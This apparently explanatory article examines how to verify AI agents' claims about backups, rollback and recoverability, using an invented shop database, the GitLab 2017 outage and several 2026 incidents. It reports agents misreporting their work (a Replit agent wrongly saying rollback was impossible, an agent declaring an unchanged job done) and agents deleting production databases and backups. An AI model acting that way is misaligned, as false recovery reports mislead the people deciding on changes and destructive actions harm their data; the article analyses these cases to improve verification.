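# Verifying AI agents' claims about backups, rollback and recoverability

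## What agents claim about backups and undoing changes

A recovery claim is a statement that a backup exists, that a change can be undone, that lost data has been restored, or that it cannot be recovered. AI agents now make such claims as they edit files, alter databases and run servers on people's behalf. People approve a risky change because an agent has reported a backup, or stop looking for lost data because it has reported that none survives. In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a company's live database and then wrongly told its user that a rollback was impossible, which delayed the recovery, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*.

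Many of these claims are hard to check because they concern events that have not happened yet. For example, a record of an agent's past actions cannot include a restore that someone may need later.

### Agents, tools and the state of a system

An AI agent is a language model combined with a program that lets it act. The model writes a request, such as a command to run or a database query. The program carries it out and returns the result, which the model reads before writing the next request. Each request is a tool call, and a long task may take hundreds.

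Tool calls change things outside the conversation. Engineers call everything the agent can act on its environment. The environment's state is its condition at a given moment, including which files exist, what they contain and which rows a database holds. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript, the complete record of one attempt at a task, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. An agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

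An agent's report can differ from the system's actual state because the model composes the report from the text in front of it (earlier messages, tool output, notes and checklists). *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recounts a practitioner's story of an agent that resumed an unfinished coding job. The earlier attempt had changed no code, but it had left a clean folder and a nearly complete task list. The resumed agent ticked off the remaining items and declared the job done, again without changing any code. This is only one anecdote, but it is plausible that an agent would rely on the notes without checking the code. Jarmak recommends taking evidence from the system that holds the state. For a claim about a database change, that means inspecting the resulting database structure and running a test on an isolated database.

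For the flight, a single lookup settles the matter. Recovery claims are often harder than that, and an example helps to show why.

### The orders database

In this invented example, a shop keeps its orders in a production database, the live one that its website and warehouse depend on. The database runs on PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source system. One table holds the orders, with a row for each order and columns for details such as customer, price and delivery instructions.

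The owner of a database table asks an agent to tidy it. At 14:00, when the table holds 120,000 orders, the agent saves a dump, a file from which a database server can rebuild the table. At 14:05 it deletes the column of delivery instructions, which it assumes is unused. Customers place another 600 orders between the dump and 16:00. The agent reports that the backup is saved and that the change can be rolled back at any time.

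The dump is a backup. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *backup* as a "copy of files and programs made to facilitate recovery if necessary." A snapshot records the state of a disk, database or folder at one moment, and the system that takes it often keeps it on the same storage as the original. Restoring means rebuilding usable data from a backup or snapshot.

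Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state and discarding whatever changed since. The discarding is easy to forget. Someone who restores the dump into a new, empty database leaves the shop's live table alone, whereas someone who rolls the live table back to 14:00 removes everything that arrived afterwards. (SQL, the language of most databases, also has a ROLLBACK command, but it cancels only changes that the database has not yet made final. By 16:00 the loss of the column has long been final.)

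Two further terms describe how good a recovery is. The recovery point is the moment to which a restore brings the data back, which determines how much recent data is lost. The recovery time is how long the restore takes. Both usually appear as targets. NIST's *RPO* defines the recovery point objective as the point in time to which an organisation must recover its data after an outage. VITA's *Recovery Point Objective (RPO)*, from the glossary of Virginia's state technology agency, also gives it as a length of time, the longest period of data loss that is tolerable. NIST defines the recovery time objective as a limit on how long a system's components may spend in recovery, and Ohio State University reproduces this definition for its staff. An actual recovery can miss these targets. If the shop can tolerate losing fifteen minutes of orders, a restore at 16:00 from the 14:00 dump misses the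 target by an hour and three quarters, even if it runs without errors. Nobody in the example has measured the recovery time.

### Four kinds of recovery claim

Recovery claims come in four kinds, and it takes different facts to make each of them true:

- existence: "I made a backup";
- capability: "this can be undone";
- completion: "everything is restored";
- impossibility: "the data is gone".

People usually check agents' claims about backups and undoing changes with whatever evidence is easiest to get. They read a log, which is a program's running record of its own actions, list the files in a folder with their names, sizes and times, or compare two files, often using checksums. A checksum is a short value computed from a file's contents, and two files with different contents will almost certainly have different checksums.

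An existence claim is true if the copy is there. A log can show that the dump command ran at 14:00 and ended without an error, but it takes a file listing to show that the file is still there at 16:00. Comparing the file against a checksum from 14:00 also shows that it hasn't changed since then. This evidence may be enough for an existence claim, but that claim is weaker than it sounds. NIST's definition of a backup depends on why someone made the copy, so a useless copy can satisfy it. For example, the PostgreSQL dump program has an option that writes out the structure of a table and none of its rows. An agent that used this option by mistake would leave a file with the right name, the right date and a matching checksum, but no orders in it. The owner who reads "I made a backup" will take it to mean that the orders are safe, which is a capability claim.

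A capability claim is true if an attempt to undo the change would succeed. It is incomplete unless we know who would make the attempt, when, and what would count as success. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration: someone must have recorded the prior state in full, the person or agent undoing the change must already have the authority to write that state back, and no outside party can have seen or acted on the changed state. The paper notes that an audit log may meet the first requirement but fail the other two. In the orders example, a driver who has already left a parcel on the wrong doorstep because the delivery instructions were missing has acted on the changed state, and restoring the column would not correct that delivery.

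A capability claim is therefore conditional. It means that an action would work if someone tried it. Similarly, seeing a spare key in a drawer, or a receipt for when it was cut, doesn't establish that the key would open the door. Logs and listings may make success likely, and an experienced administrator can infer a good deal from them, but they record only the past and the present, not what would happen if someone tried.

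A completion claim that "everything" was restored is hard to verify, even though the restore is over and its result can be inspected. A log may show that a restore ran to the end, but by default PostgreSQL's command-line client continues after an error, which can leave what the manual's *SQL Dump* chapter calls a partially restored database. Comparing the restored table with its state at 14:00 is a much better check and would catch rows the restore missed, but it can also mislead. If the live table at 16:00 exactly matches its 14:00 state, the 600 newer orders are not in it. Waghmare and Sufi produced the same effect on a small scale. They undid the creation of a table after someone had added a row to it, and the database matched its starting state because the row was lost.

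A completion claim should state what its author checked. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that revise their own memory and skills, calls reports of repair in such agents "recovery claims". In these agents, a deleted item may remain in a summary or a shared file. According to the survey, a recovery claim should state which of these derived copies someone has repaired and tested, which remain inaccessible, and what uncertainty prevents a broader guarantee. The same advice applies to databases with little change.

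A claim that recovery is impossible is also conditional. It is true only if every recovery route would fail, where a route is one particular way of getting the data back with the tool, the stored copy and the authority it needs. A log can show that one command failed, and a file listing can show that one folder holds no backup, but neither rules out other routes. Comparing files helps only once someone has found a second file to compare. When a user drops a column, PostgreSQL hides it from queries but does not physically remove it, and reclaims the space over time as the existing rows change. In the dropped-column example, every query for the delivery instructions fails at 14:06, so an agent could honestly report that they no longer exist. But they are in the dump, and the old values are also still on the disk, although reading them there would take specialist tools and access to the server's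 files.

### What the agent's report leaves unsaid

In its report about the orders, the agent combines an existence claim ("the backup is saved") with a capability claim ("can be rolled back at any time"). Even if the agent is sincere and the file is where it should be, the owner still lacks most of what they would need to make a decision.

The agent did not report how much the dump contains. If it dumped only the orders table, the file leaves out whatever that table depends on. According to *pg_dump*, PostgreSQL's manual page for the dump program, such a file is not guaranteed to restore by itself into a clean database. For example, an order may refer to a row in a customers table that is not in the dump. The file also holds the table as it was when the dump began, so it lacks any later orders. If the shop takes orders at an even pace of five a minute, about 25 customers ordered between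 14:00 and 14:05. The dump does not include their delivery instructions, which were saved in the column before the agent dropped it.

When an agent says it saved a backup, it hasn't specified where. The dump program can run on any machine that can reach the database, so the file may be in a temporary workspace that disappears when the agent's session ends, or on the database server's own disk. In the second case, the backup and the original share a failure domain, meaning that a single fault or command can destroy both. Backups on a separate machine can also share a failure domain with the original if the same permissions apply to both. Jarmak cites a practitioner's account in which the same credentials gave access to the live database and its backups, and nobody could recover the backups after an agent deleted the database.

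An agent that says a change "can be rolled back" hasn't specified who can do it. Making a dump requires permission to read the tables, but loading one can require much more. The users who own the tables must already exist on the receiving server, and the commands that reassign ownership fail unless a superuser (an administrator with unrestricted rights) or the owner of everything in the file runs them. The agent evidently had strong rights at 14:05, since PostgreSQL lets only a table's owner or a superuser drop a column, but the person who finds the problem at midnight may not have those rights.

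A backup can support the claim "at any time" only for as long as somebody keeps it, and the report gives no retention period. Even if the shop keeps the file forever, a rollback would lose five more orders with every minute that passes, because the backup contains nothing after 14:00.

The report does not mention the 600 new orders. These are later writes, meaning legitimate changes made after the mistaken one. PostgreSQL documents a command that reloads a dump of a whole database into the original database, discarding its current contents. Restoring such a dump this way would recover 120,000 sets of delivery instructions but delete 600 orders that customers have placed and perhaps paid for. A more careful administrator would load the dump into a separate database and copy back only the delivery instructions column, matching rows by order number. The 600 orders would survive, with blank delivery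 instructions. Either procedure might be called "rolling back the change", and the owner would care very much which one the agent meant.

### The thesis

One strict view is that only an attempted restore verifies a recovery claim. On this view, logs, listings and checksums can give reasons for confidence or show that a claim is false, but they can't establish that the data would come back. The attempt is usually a restore test, in which someone restores the backup to a separate place and checks the result against requirements written down beforehand.

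PostgreSQL includes a program, *pg_verifybackup*, that checks a backup of a whole server's files against a list made when the backup was taken. Its manual page for version 18.3 says that the program "does not and cannot include every check" that a running server will perform, and that users "should still perform test restores".

Under the thesis, the agent's report to the shop is unverified at 16:00. To verify it, someone has to load the dump into an empty database, count 120,000 orders, and find the delivery instructions in them. Someone also has to show, on a copy of the current table, that the column can be restored without removing the other 600 orders.

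## Why a backup that exists may not restore

Suppose the shop's owner, after the trouble with the delivery instructions, has someone set up proper backups. Every night at 02:00 a program dumps the whole database, compresses and encrypts the file, and uploads it to another company's storage. After a year there are 365 files, but it's possible that none of them would get the shop running again after a disaster.

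Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter in the company's book on running large services, defines a backup, unlike an archive, as something that can be loaded back into an application. Archives are for auditors and lawyers, and retrieving something from one can take a week without much trouble. By this definition, the shop's 365 files are backups only if they load, while NIST's looser definition covers them either way. The chapter repeats a saying among engineers that nobody really wants backups, only restores. *How Can We Make Data Integrity Easy?* (Ratnapala, 2022), a conference talk by a Google engineer, adds that people need recovery rather than restores. A restore would put the shop's data back in a database, but recovery isn't complete until customers can order again.

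### From the backup job to a working shop

A scheduled backup job can stop running because a password expires, a disk fills up, or someone replaces the server and forgets to copy the schedule. Nobody notices, because the website works equally well without backups. Google's chapter compares this to a light bulb that failed some time before anyone flicked the switch. Many teams rely on an alert that goes out when a job fails, but the alert can also fail, and the silence then looks like success. The chapter instead recommends an alert that fires when the regular signal of success stops arriving.

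A backup job can run and still produce an empty or partial file. This happens when an agent dumps a table's structure without its rows. It can also happen when the dump program sends its output straight to a compression program. If the dump program crashes halfway, the compression program still finishes normally and leaves a valid compressed file with only half the database in it. By default, the command line reports only the last program's result, so the log shows a success. The file's size would reveal the problem, but only to someone who knows how big the file should be.

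A complete file can become corrupt in storage. Comparing checksums will catch that if someone computed the first checksum when the file was good. It won't catch damage that was already in the live database, because the dump copies damaged rows along with sound ones. Such damage is common. Google studied 19 of its own data recoveries and found that the most common losses visible to users came from software bugs that deleted data or broke references between records. The hardest cases involved slow, low-grade damage that people discovered weeks or months after the bug's release.

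A backup can therefore be too old or too new. A copy that is too old lacks recent orders. But if the shop keeps only the last seven files and finds out after three weeks that a bug has been blanking customers' addresses, all seven copies are too new. The shop would need a file from before the bug, and someone would have to merge the old addresses into the current table.

Whoever restores the file must also be able to read it. If the shop keeps its only copy of the encryption key on the database server, a fire that destroys the server also makes the backups useless. The software version matters too, because PostgreSQL does not guarantee that an older server can load a dump from a newer one. The restore also needs a machine with enough space, and sometimes other people's cooperation. Google's list of things to confirm in advance includes whether recovery depends on anything outside the team's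 control, such as a tape vault that isn't open around the clock.

A good copy is no help if it shares a failure domain with the original. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports a case in which an agent deleted a production database and its volume-level backups with a single request to the hosting company Railway. Replication, which keeps a second server continuously up to date with the first, protects against a broken machine but also copies a mistaken deletion, probably before anyone can stop it. Google's chapter calls replication a "classic but flawed" answer to whether a team has a backup. It advises storing copies on different kinds of system, so that a fault in one kind cannot reach them all. Google kept tape backups of Gmail for this reason.

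Finally, the restored data has to work with the application and match the data in other systems. A year-old dump has the table structure that the website used a year ago, and the current code may not work with it. If someone restores the shop's database to 02:00, the payment company will still have a record of every charge since then, for orders that are no longer in the database. Google's chapter describes the same difficulty in services that back up several datastores independently, where engineers have to work out which restored records belong with which live ones.

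### GitLab, 31 January 2017

GitLab runs GitLab.com, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. In early 2017 the company lost nearly all of its production database and found that most of its recovery procedures did not work. Its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) is a frank account of how this happened.

The site depended on one PostgreSQL server, the primary. A secondary server kept a replica and could take over if the primary failed. On the evening of 31 January, the load on the database rose, partly because of spam and partly because a background job was deleting the account of a GitLab employee whom a troll had reported for abuse. The secondary fell behind, and by about 23:00 UTC the primary had discarded records of changes that the secondary had not yet copied, so replication stopped. To restart it, engineers had to empty the secondary's data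 directory and copy the whole database again.

GitLab's engineers emptied the secondary's database directory, but the copying program hung and printed nothing useful. It was waiting for the primary to start sending data, which is normal, but neither GitLab's own instructions nor the program's documentation made this clear. At about 23:30, an engineer wondered whether earlier attempts had left stray files behind and went to empty the directory again, but emptied the primary's by mistake. The engineer noticed and stopped the command after a second or two. GitLab's first report put the database at around 300 GB, of which about 4.5 GB was left.

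GitLab had four recovery procedures. Replication was no use, since the engineers had already wiped the secondary in order to repair it.

The second was a daily dump, which a scheduled job was supposed to upload to Amazon's storage service, but the storage folder was empty. The job had been using version 9.2 of PostgreSQL's dump program on a version 9.6 database, and the program stops with an error when the versions differ that much. GitLab's installation package selects the version by inspecting the database's data directory. The job ran on an application server, which has no such directory, so the package fell back on its default, version 9.2. The system sent an email whenever the job failed, but the receiving mail server rejected the emails because they lacked DMARC authentication.

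The third procedure was a daily snapshot of whole disks on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. GitLab had switched this on for its file servers but not for its database servers, because staff assumed the other procedures were enough. Staff also tried not to rely on these snapshots because they could be slow to restore, and one had taken more than a week.

That left the snapshots GitLab took with LVM, a Linux tool for managing disks. GitLab made one every 24 hours to refresh its staging environment, a private copy of the site for testing changes. The latest scheduled snapshot was almost a day old, but GitLab used a newer one that an engineer who wanted fresher data for a load test had taken by hand at about 17:20, some six hours before the deletion.

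Copying the data from staging back to production took around 18 hours because GitLab had put staging on cheap disks to save money. The copy also lacked webhooks, the settings through which GitLab.com notifies other websites about events. The staging procedure deletes them so that a test site can't set off real actions. Engineers loaded the snapshot again into a separate database, skipped the deletion, and transferred the webhooks from there. They raised the database's ID counters by 100,000 so that new records would not reuse the numbers of lost ones. They finished at about 18:00 UTC on 1 February.

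The restore brought back the database as it was at 17:20. GitLab estimated that it had lost about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code survived because GitLab stored it separately, and staff used it to re-create the lost projects in a basic form, without their discussions.

According to the postmortem, nobody had been testing the backups regularly because nobody was responsible for doing so. Afterwards GitLab began taking hourly snapshots, published a dashboard of its dumps, and planned to automate restore tests and assign an owner for "data durability".

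Someone who asked on the afternoon of 31 January whether GitLab.com had backups could have been told, honestly but wrongly, that it did. The configuration called for a daily dump, but no dump existed. An AI agent that could read the configuration files and internal documentation, but not the storage folder, could easily have made the same mistake. The snapshot used to restore the site was arguably not a backup by NIST's definition, since the engineer had made it for a load test rather than for recovery.

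The GitLab incident, often cited as an argument for restore tests, only partly supports them. Anyone who had looked in the storage folder would have found the worst failure in a minute, without restoring anything. That check would not have revealed that the staging copy took 18 hours to move or that it lacked webhooks. An engineer who knew the disks and the staging procedure well might have predicted both, but GitLab was unsure whether even the original snapshot still contained the webhooks, and found out by loading it.

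### Testing, and how often restores fail

Google's chapter comes close to the strict view of recovery claims. It says that a team knows it can recover its recent state only if it actually does so, and that parts of the recovery process can break even after a recent success. It recommends automatic, continuous tests because people who have to run them by hand do so rarely and badly.

Official standards are less demanding. NIST's catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, SP 800-53, covers backups in control CP-9. One enhancement of that control calls for testing backups for media reliability and information integrity. Another calls for restoring selected system functions from a sample of backups. NIST includes the first in its baselines for moderate-impact and high-impact systems, but the second only in the high-impact baseline. An organisation could arguably satisfy the first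 by reading its files back and comparing checksums, which would not have exposed a missing key or an incompatible application. NIST's guide to contingency planning, SP 800-34, goes further and includes recovery on another platform from backup media among the things to test. Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss* proposes judging the result of such a test by data integrity, recovery time and recovery point.

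Sampling is useful because restoring everything can be impossible. According to a calculation in Google's chapter, a single task reading 700 petabytes from an ordinary disk interface would take about eighty years. Google spreads such work over many machines and verifies older data once, after it has stopped changing. An organisation of that size can't restore everything every night, so its confidence in the whole has to rest partly on the pieces it has tested. The shop's database would fit on a laptop, so the shop could test a full restore.

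Surveys are a poor way to find out how often restores fail. An organisation that never attempts a restore has no failures to report, however bad its backups are, and organisations that do attempt them can mean different things by failure. When a company that sells backup software pays for the survey, it also has an interest in an alarming result. Even a careful vendor survey would measure what administrators remember and are willing to admit, not the share of existing backups that would restore.

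A case with measurements is more informative, although it is only one event. In March 2012 a Google Music user complained that the service was skipping tracks. Engineers traced the problem to a program that removes music after users delete it. A new version, first run on 6 February, had wrongly removed about 600,000 tracks belonging to 21,000 users.

When the engineers searched the tape backups, they found 436,223 of the tracks. The program had deleted the other 161,000 or so before anyone backed them up. Google asked for 5,337 tapes to be trucked back from offsite storage, but a contractor left out 1,862 of them. Another 17 tapes were bad, but the team had written the files with enough redundancy to rebuild them from other tapes. The team had expected the recovery to take two days. It took seven, two of which the engineers spent on an unrelated emergency. They recovered all 436,223 tracks.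 Most of the others were purchased or promotional tracks, which Google replaced from the store's own copies. For the rest, it had users' computers upload the files again.

The failure rate in this episode depends on what one counts. About 27% of the lost tracks had no backup, and about 0.3% of the tapes were bad. All the tracks on tape were recovered, but later than planned. Someone who answers "yes, we had a restore failure" in a survey could mean any of these, so I would put little weight on a single percentage.

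Google's recovery of Gmail data in February 2011 went more smoothly. Staff had simulated such a restore many times and could tell users roughly how long it would take. They recovered more than 99% of the data before the estimated time, and all user accounts within several hours of it. Both stories come from a Google book that recommends the company's own methods, though the Music story includes plenty that went wrong.

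### Two losses in 2026

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, citing anonymous sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* about a month before its premiere. According to the summary in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), the sources said that the production company had given the agent access to the server holding the edited material, and that the agent had deleted the whole project with no way to re-create it. A press officer for the show confirmed a "technical breakdown" but did not know of any AI involvement.

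The broadcaster, TV4, then gave the newspaper its own account. Gil (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* that programme director Mia Lindqvist first said it was unclear what had happened, but that "the big problem is that their backup didn't work". TV4 later said its investigation had found that the cause was "the human factor" at the production company, Mastiff, and "not AI". Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* kept the agent in its headline but reported TV4's finding in the text. Priestley (2026) led with the denial in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*.

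TV4 commissioned the show, so it isn't neutral, but it did investigate, and a named executive spoke for it. On this evidence the case doesn't belong on a list of agents' mistakes, but the backup still failed when people needed it, whoever deleted the files. It isn't clear from Lindqvist's remark whether the backup was missing, incomplete, out of date or unreadable, so the failure can't be matched to a particular step. The raw footage survived, but Lindqvist said the editors would have to cut everything again from scratch. The premiere, planned for 22 November, moved to 2027. Lindqvist's assurance that the raw material was "no problem" doesn't contradict the anonymous sources' claim that nobody could recover the edit, because the assurance was only about the footage.

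An agent does seem to have caused a smaller loss that July. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* reproduces part of a Reddit post by a developer who was trying Anthropic's coding agent and wrote that it had wiped the entire database within ten minutes. The agent was running Claude Opus 5, and the developer had given it direct access to the production database of a personal website, hosted on Supabase.

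The agent was repairing the database's structure with Prisma, a tool that compares the structure a program expects with the one that exists. Prisma makes this comparison using a second, disposable database, known as a shadow database. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), written for the tool's maker, explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. The agent entered the production database's address as the shadow database's address, so Prisma emptied the production database.

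Antipov (2026) reports in the Russian news article *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame", quoting the agent) that the reset affected all 22 tables, including users, reviews, nearly 130 entries about software tools and 21 configurations for comparing them. Prisma then rebuilt the tables from the project's migrations, which are files that record each change to the database's structure so that a program can re-create it from scratch. The migrations were out of date and did not include two tables, for blog posts and access keys, so these did not come back even as empty tables.

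Like GitLab's daily dump, the migrations folder was where people expected it to be, and nobody seems to have noticed that it no longer worked. A person or an agent could reasonably have cited it as a way to rebuild the database's structure. Someone who checked the rebuilt database by looking for familiar table names would have found 20 of the 22, all empty.

The developer recovered part of the contents from backups and more from other places where the data survived. According to the AI Incident Database, the developer eventually recovered or rebuilt most of it. Antipov reports that reconstructing the site and refilling the database still took unplanned work.

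## What it means to undo a change

Undoing takes a system from its present state to some other state, and people can disagree about which state that should be. The prior state is how things stood just before the mistake. The corrected state is how things would stand now if nobody had made the mistake. If nothing else has happened in between, the two are identical, which is why the undo command in a word processor rarely confuses anyone. In the shop's database they drifted apart within two hours of the agent dropping the column of delivery instructions:

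| State of the orders table | Orders | Delivery instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Prior state, just before 14:05 | 120,025 | for every order |
| Present state, 16:00 | 120,600 | none |
| Corrected state, 16:00 | 120,600 | for every order |
| The dump, taken at 14:00 | 120,000 | for every order |

The dump doesn't match the corrected state, and that state can't be rebuilt by combining the dump with the live table. After 14:05 the shop had nowhere to save delivery instructions, so it never recorded the ones 575 customers would have given.

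Engineers and researchers use "undo" and "recover" for several operations that end in different states. Some of these operations would not restore any delivery instructions.

### Cancelling a transaction before it commits

A database transaction is a group of changes that the database applies all together or not at all. If the transaction commits, the changes become final. If it aborts, none of its effects survive, and other transactions never see them, according to *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981). Because nobody saw the changes, nobody can have relied on them, so cancelling them restores the prior state and leaves nothing else to correct.

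The database does this with a log. With each change, it records how to reverse that change, and after an abort it works through the records backwards. Gray compares the log to the string that Theseus unrolled in the Labyrinth and followed back out after killing the Minotaur. The string could not undo the killing. Gray calls an action that nobody can undo "real", such as operating a cash dispenser or an aeroplane's wings. Committing a transaction is also a real action.

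PostgreSQL lets a user drop a column inside a transaction, so the shop's agent could have dropped it, inspected the result and cancelled the change. But the transaction would have locked everyone else out of the table until the agent decided, and the shop could not have taken orders during that time. This protection is therefore practical only if the agent can decide within seconds.

Some agents have no time at all in which to cancel a change. Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool that lets agents update a database in SQLite, a small database system that runs inside other programs. The tool committed each update before returning its result, so there was no open transaction left for a later ROLLBACK command to cancel. An agent that knows SQL well could easily promise a rollback that wouldn't work here.

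### Restoring an earlier state after the commit

After a commit, someone has to rebuild the earlier state from a record of it. Restoring it exactly requires a complete record, the authority to write it back, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The shop's record is missing 25 orders, and couriers have already acted on the change by leaving without instructions.

Later transactions can also depend on the mistaken change in ways that are hard to see. In *Undo differences between Z2 and Z3*, a message to the developers of an object database, Fulton (2006) gives an example. Two transactions run the same code, which adds an item to a folder if it isn't already there. The first adds the item, so the second writes nothing. If someone then undoes only the first transaction, the item disappears, even though the second relied on it being there. Fulton advised against using undo except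 in emergencies.

The shop could have the same problem. Suppose a second agent notices at 15:00 that the column is missing and removes the matching box from the checkout page. If the column is restored at 16:00, the shop can store instructions again, but customers still have no way to enter them.

One answer is to replay the later writes instead of discarding them. USENIX's *Support Operator Trial and Error?*, a slide about a research project at Berkeley, lists three steps: rewind the system, repair the error, and redo what users did in the meantime. Brown and Patterson's *Undo for Operators* describes an email store they built to work this way. It logs users' interactions, replays them into the repaired system, and could keep days or weeks of that log on a single disk. With this approach, the shop would return to 14:05, leave the column alone, and process the later orders again.

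The replay can contradict what people have already seen. If the repair is a better spam filter, for example, a message that someone read yesterday may be missing today. Brown and Patterson's system tracks these inconsistencies and compensates for them. The system also needs the log, which someone must have set up before the mistake. The shop has no such log, and even a perfect one would not contain instructions that customers were never able to enter.

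### Compensation

Compensation is a further action that makes up for an earlier one without restoring the exact prior state. Colombo and Pace's 2011 survey, *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, describes rollback as a perfect reversal that leaves no trace of the action or its reversal. Compensation leaves evidence of the original action in place and adds a correction. In an example from the website Enterprise Integration Patterns, reversing a mistaken bank transfer returns the balance to its old value but leaves two entries in the account.

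Colombo and Pace trace the idea from the early 1970s through Gray's paper to "Sagas" (1987) by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem. A saga is a long job divided into short transactions, each of which commits separately and has a counter-transaction in case a later step fails. Splitting the job avoids locking everyone else out for hours or days, but it lets other people see and act on the intermediate results.

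The survey uses an online bookshop as an example. To fill an order, the system reduces the stock count, then packs the books and charges the customer at the same time, and finally arranges a courier. If no courier is available, the system refunds the customer and unpacks the books, then raises the stock count again and emails an explanation. If the charge fails, the system first has to check whether packing had finished, because there may be nothing to unpack. If one of these compensating steps fails, a person takes over.

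Some compensating actions come much closer than others to undoing a change. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) describe a range from traditional undo to special-purpose actions designed for a single application. An example near the special-purpose end, from Enterprise Integration Patterns, is phoning a customer to ask them to ignore a mailed letter. The business and the customer must decide whether that is good enough, so you can't settle it by comparing two copies of a database.

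Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* warns that compensating steps can fail, that they need enough saved information to reverse each original step, and that some failures require a person to intervene. It advises designers to identify irreversible steps and put them after all the critical checks.

The obvious way for the shop to compensate is to write to the 600 customers who ordered after the dump and ask where they want their parcels left. Some won't reply, but the answers would bring the table closer to the corrected state than restoring the dump alone would.

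### Still being able to finish the task

Research on AI agents often uses "recoverable" to mean that an agent can still complete its task after a mistake. *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026), a paper on training agents, tests this by having a teacher model make several attempts that continue from an agent's error and several that first roll it back. It classifies the error as recoverable if at least half of the continuing attempts succeed, and as "irreversible-but-avoidable" if at most a quarter of them succeed and at least half of the rolled-back attempts do. It classifies all other errors as ambiguous.

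This is reasonable to measure for training, but it is not restoration. The shop's agent was told to tidy a table. After dropping the column, it could still finish that task, and arguably already had, without restoring the column.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, looked for the point at which a failed run could no longer be recovered. Much of their data comes from τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. Each task has a reference list of changes that produces the correct final database. At every point in a failed run, they applied the reference changes still outstanding and checked whether the database reached the correct state. If this worked at one point but not at the next, the run had passed a point of no return.

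In the main set of runs, all by one small model, the goal was no longer reachable by this test in 66 of 596 failures, or 11.1%. The share was 36.4% on airline tasks and 2.3% on retail tasks. In most of the other failures the agent had stopped too early, so the goal was still reachable partly because there was little or nothing to undo. The test may also overstate the damage, since it tries only the reference changes. An agent that booked the wrong flight might still be able to cancel it and book the right one.

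Across further settings, Naagarajan and Streif report the share of failures in which the goal became unreachable. It ranged from 0% for one model on airline tasks to 87.4% for agents doing telecom support, and was 7.6% for a coding agent. A higher figure therefore means that someone could still have rescued a smaller share of the failures.

The coding figure of 7.6% doesn't seem to fit that definition. The researchers inserted the reference repair after each step of a coding run and ran the project's tests. When they checked only whether the repair could still be applied, 52.4% of the failures were unrecoverable. Running the tests is a stricter check, so it should normally find more unrecoverable failures than that, and certainly not as few as 7.6%. The researchers also report locating a decisive step in 120 of the 198 coding runs. The 7.6% may therefore be the share that stayed recoverable,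 in which case the two ends of the range measure opposite things. Either way, the figures don't show how often anyone can restore what an agent has changed.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi propose sorting agents' actions into five classes before the agent acts. The shop examples in this table are invented:

| Class | What recovery takes | Example in the shop | Suggested default |
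|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changes | Counting the orders | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | A recorded prior state that the agent's principal can write back and no outsider has seen | Editing a private draft after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action with a bounded cost and an acceptable result | Charging a card by mistake and refunding it | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
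| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Locking a colleague out of the system | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Emailing the customer list to a stranger | Never act without authorisation |

The principal is whoever's authority counts when someone tries to reverse the action. The same edit can be R1 for an administrator and R3 for an agent that must ask an administrator for help. An agent can't move an action into R1 by planning to make a copy. The action keeps its original class unless someone confirms the copy beforehand.

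The paper applies the scheme to 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. It puts 333 in R0. Of the other 203, which change something, it rates 31 as restorable and 115 as irreversible. These are draft judgements made with AI assistance and based on the broadest effect each tool can have, so they don't measure how often real actions are irreversible.

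MCP already lets a tool's maker flag it as read-only or destructive. Translating those flags into the five classes produced a different class from the authors' draft for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. One reason is that makers can't use the "destructive" flag to indicate that a refund is available.

Sufi reviewed the draft ratings of 150 tools and rated 148 of them, 139 by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were more severe and six were milder. Only one of the 31 tools that the draft had placed in R1 stayed there. Many of the differences concerned whether outsiders might have seen a change and who could reverse it. Because Sufi was a coauthor and saw the AI's suggestions, the match rate is weak evidence of which labels are right. But someone who helped design the scheme disagreed with its draft about half the time,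 so an agent's unexplained "this is reversible" deserves some suspicion.

### Testing particular undo procedures

Waghmare and Sufi also ran recovery procedures on small artificial files and databases. In the file experiment, a program saved a copy of a text file, an agent then edited the file, and in some cases another writer changed it again. They compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit: restoring the saved copy, restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since, and a three-way merge. A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to remove only the agent's change.

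| After the agent's edit | Put the copy back | Put it back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original returns | Original returns | Original returns |
| Someone edits another paragraph | Later edit lost | File left alone | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| Someone edits the same line | Later edit lost | File left alone | File left alone |

Each result held for four variants of the file, which differed in their characters and line endings, making 36 observations. In the other 12, no saved copy was available, and the system withheld the agent's edit. Putting the whole copy back restored the starting text perfectly, but it erased the later work in all eight cases where there was any.

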